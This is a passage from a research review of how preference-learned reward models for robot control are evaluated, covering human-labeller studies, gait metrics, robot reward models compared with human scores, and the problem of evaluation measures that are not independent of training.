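All six labellers still judge by the true reward. Random errors average out, so asking the mistaken labeller about the same pair many times and taking the majority answer would reproduce the oracle's answer. The short-sighted labeller's error is systematic, but it counts nothing that the true reward omits. Real people may want something else entirely, disagree with one another or change their standards as they watch. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and they accept that a real person may not match any single setting.

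### How often people give the labels

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveys 45 studies of preference learning published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm on people other than its authors. Of those, only 41% (at most nine studies) included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. Simulated labels may not be a safe substitute, since Muslimani and Taylor cite a 2024 study by Metcalf and colleagues in which algorithms' results differed between simulated and human labels.

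Their own study had 16 participants, 12 of them with a background in AI or machine learning. It tested a method that first trains the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest possible reward, so people don't have to label it. Twelve people taught a cart to swing up a pole with 48 comparisons, and seven taught a pendulum to swing up with 40. In both tasks, the new method significantly beat PEBBLE on final return or learning speed.

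On the cart task, the method did about as well with human labels as with simulated ones. But the team had chosen tasks that need few labels, and when the goal is to swing the pole up, what a person wants is unlikely to differ much from the built-in reward. Even with few labels, each session took 60 to 90 minutes, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

### R4's human raters

Kharyal and colleagues ran a relearning test with human labels on R4, their method that matches ranks to ratings. Of the eight people who took part, seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper. For each person and task, the team fitted five reward models to 100 ratings and trained a new policy on each model.

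The raters could choose their own scale, add a lower grade if they saw something worse than expected, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 grades. Some grades contained only one clip, unlike the balanced datasets in the team's simulated experiments.

R4 still did much better than the older rating loss. Its policies averaged a true return of −27.7 on Reacher, compared with −44.6 for the older loss, and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724. Both differences were statistically significant. Simulated ratings gave only slightly better results than human ones. Five of the participants completed a workload survey and rated the work as light, at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

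People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, which a simulated labeller would not do. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences missing from the true reward. The raters could also have been inconsistent, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers scored the policies with the true reward. If a reward model had learned a preference missing from the true reward, its policy would not have scored higher for it and might have scored lower.

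The instructions also brought the raters' judgements closer to the formula. For Hopper, they ranked behaviours from worst to best: falling immediately, standing briefly, hopping once and hopping several times in a row. For Reacher, they recommended slow, controlled movements and staying near the target. Such guidance is reasonable for teaching a particular task, but it means the study tested whether people can pass on a goal they were given, not whether the method can learn a goal they chose themselves.

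Clip length was another cue in Hopper. Clips lasted up to 200 steps but stopped when the robot fell, so longer clips were usually better, and a constant reward of +1 per step would already rank many of them correctly. R4's average of 1,410 is above the roughly 1,000 that a robot gets by standing still, so the robot probably learned more from R4's rewards than how to stay upright. A comparison with a constant-reward baseline would show how much more.

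In the Hopper part of their user study, White and colleagues assessed the trained policies by watching how the robot behaved instead of using the true reward.

### Orbits and spinning poles

Another way to avoid the true reward is to teach a behaviour that the task's designers never intended. Shin and colleagues did this after finding that trivial rewards worked on many D4RL datasets. Using data of a ball rolling between random points in an open area, they taught the ball to circle the area anticlockwise. No recorded segment contained a full orbit, so the policy had to join pieces of different journeys. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons. They also taught the ball to trace a "2" and a "Z". In a separate maze, they used 25 comparisons to teach it to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region.

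Copying the data would not produce an orbit, so success here is evidence that the learned reward contributed. The only evidence of success is pictures of the ball's path, which are convincing for a shape this simple but hard to use for comparing two good methods.

For CartPole, the team recorded 1,000 random runs of 200 steps, with the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls removed. From these runs they trained three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. They measured the result by counting the steps on which the cart stayed in view and the pole balanced or spun as intended.

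| Behaviour | Average steps out of 200, random data | Average steps out of 200, trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

Because every run has the same length, the first column also gives a rough estimate of what AWR would achieve with a constant reward. All three learned rewards did much better.

The two spinning tasks are mirror images, yet their results differ by 62 steps. The published standard errors are below 1.5 steps, so they probably leave out most of the variation between reward models or training runs. The count also treats slow and fast turns in the right direction the same, although the supervisor wanted the pole to spin as fast as possible.

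Shin and colleagues then ran a pilot with six people, who taught the orbit and a goal location in the medium-sized maze. All six taught an orbit nearly identical to the researcher's. For the maze, each person labelled 100 pairs, and the method chose 15 of those labels to train on. Policies trained on one person's labels scored 117 on average, and choosing from everyone's pooled labels raised this to 123. On this dataset, policies trained on the true reward scored 135, and those trained on the trivial rewards scored at most 35.

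The maze result is therefore good evidence that a few human comparisons can teach a goal. But choosing the most informative pairs gave no advantage. Fifteen labels picked at random from one person's pool did slightly better, averaging 120.

### Measuring gait from the simulator's state

Counting steps works because a script can read the pole's angle from the simulator without using the learned reward. Several 2026 papers use the same approach for more complicated movements. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that turn a request such as "walk forward with a trot gait" into a reward. In most of these systems, a language model writes the reward as a program, but one, LAPP, learns the reward from a language model's preferences between trajectories.

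For trotting and pacing, the team scores Go2, a four-legged robot, on survival, smoothness, how closely it follows the commanded speed, and how well it coordinates its feet. They multiply the four numbers so that the robot can't make up for a wrong gait with speed. For the canter, the score is the share of strides with the right footfall pattern, weighted by survival.

A video model also watched each policy and rated how well it matched the request, on a scale up to 5. The two measures often disagreed:

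| Request | Method | Gait accuracy | Video model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, trot | Language2Reward | 9.8% | 4.61 |
| Go2, trot | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| Go2, canter | Text2Reward | 67.8% | 2.72 |
| Go2, canter | CARD | 19.1% | 3.50 |
| Ant, crab-crawl | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| Ant, crab-crawl | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |

On the trot, the video model gave almost the same rating to two policies with gait accuracies of 9.8% and 86.8%. On the crab-crawl, it gave the lower rating to the policy with the better footfalls. Either measure could be at fault, because the video model may miss the timing of the feet and the footfall score may miss a posture that looks wrong. The ratings may also favour ROOT, because it uses a video model's comments to improve its rewards.

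A single forward-speed score would hide most of these differences. LAPP scored 0% on the trot but had the highest accuracy of all six methods on the canter, at 70.8%. A study that tested only one gait could have concluded either that learning from preferences fails completely or that it works best, depending on the gait.

### Robot reward models and human scores

Some developers now train general-purpose reward models that score a video of any robot against a written instruction. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three of these models with human judgement. They used recordings of real robots from RoboArena, a project in which people set a task, run several policies on it and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether the reward model's total ranked the two in the same order as the human scores.

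On picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to the low to mid 60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, accuracy was 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. If the models' totals have no ties, that range corresponds to a trajectory alignment coefficient of 0.04 to 0.24.

The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook damage. In one video, a robot lifted a lid but knocked it into a bowl, despite an instruction to avoid the bowl. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate. The predicted reward kept rising through the failures. A common test for these models would not catch this, because it only checks whether the predicted reward rises in step with the frames of an expert's video.

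Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in robotics datasets, which consist mostly of successful attempts. When they gave one of the models real videos of failures as examples, its rankings agreed better with people's and it made fewer serious errors. The coverage problem that McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah therefore seems to affect much larger models too.

Errors in the human scores could explain part of the decline on harder tasks. Suppose a model orders 75% of pairs correctly, but the recorded human order is wrong for 20% of pairs. The measured accuracy would then be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. The human order would have to be wrong for 36% of pairs to bring measured accuracy down to 57%, the middle of the range for tool use. Scoring errors seem unlikely to explain the whole decline, but having two people score the same attempts would show how much they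 explain.

### The objection that these measures are stand-ins too

Somebody had to write the formula for a good trot, just as somebody wrote Hopper's reward. A critic can therefore say that these tests replace one stand-in with another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, provide a clear example. They trained a walking reward from a language model's comparisons and scored the policies by how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity:

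score = exp(−‖v_command − v‖² / 0.25)

An error of 0.5 metres per second gives a score of 0.37. The formula for this score is also the first and most heavily weighted tracking term in the expert's hand-written reward, which MAPL is meant to replace. The language model was also instructed to prefer smaller velocity errors. MAPL matched or beat the expert reward on this score, but the expert reward also penalises collisions, large torques and other faults that the score does not measure. The result shows that the labels conveyed the velocity target, but it is weak evidence that MAPL's robot walks as well as the expert's in other respects.

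The objection is correct, but some stand-ins are still better than others. A measure is most informative if it wasn't used to make the labels, train the policy or choose the reward. Training then can't have taught the policy to exploit the measure's flaws, and a high score can't simply result from using the same formula for training and testing.

A measure can be separate from the reward formula and still fall short of this standard. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) have a language model write many candidate rewards, score each trained policy by a fixed task measure such as its success rate, and use the scores to guide the next round of candidates. This is a sensible way to find a reward that raises the success rate, but the winning score is not an independent check that the success rate captures what people want.

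A measure for testing can also be simpler than a reward for training, because it only has to detect the behaviour once it appears. A reward has to guide an unskilled agent towards the behaviour, which requires partial credit and a choice of weights. For the Hopper that learned to backflip in 2017, a script could count full backward rotations that end with the robot upright. Researchers could use that count to compare two methods of teaching the backflip, though it would be nearly useless for training an agent that can't yet jump.

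When the aim can't be measured by counting something, people can judge the finished policies. Sadikoglu and colleagues also did this, and people preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The best judges are people who gave none of the training labels and don't know which method produced each video. Judging a handful of finished policies also takes far less time than labelling the hundreds of clips needed to train a reward model.
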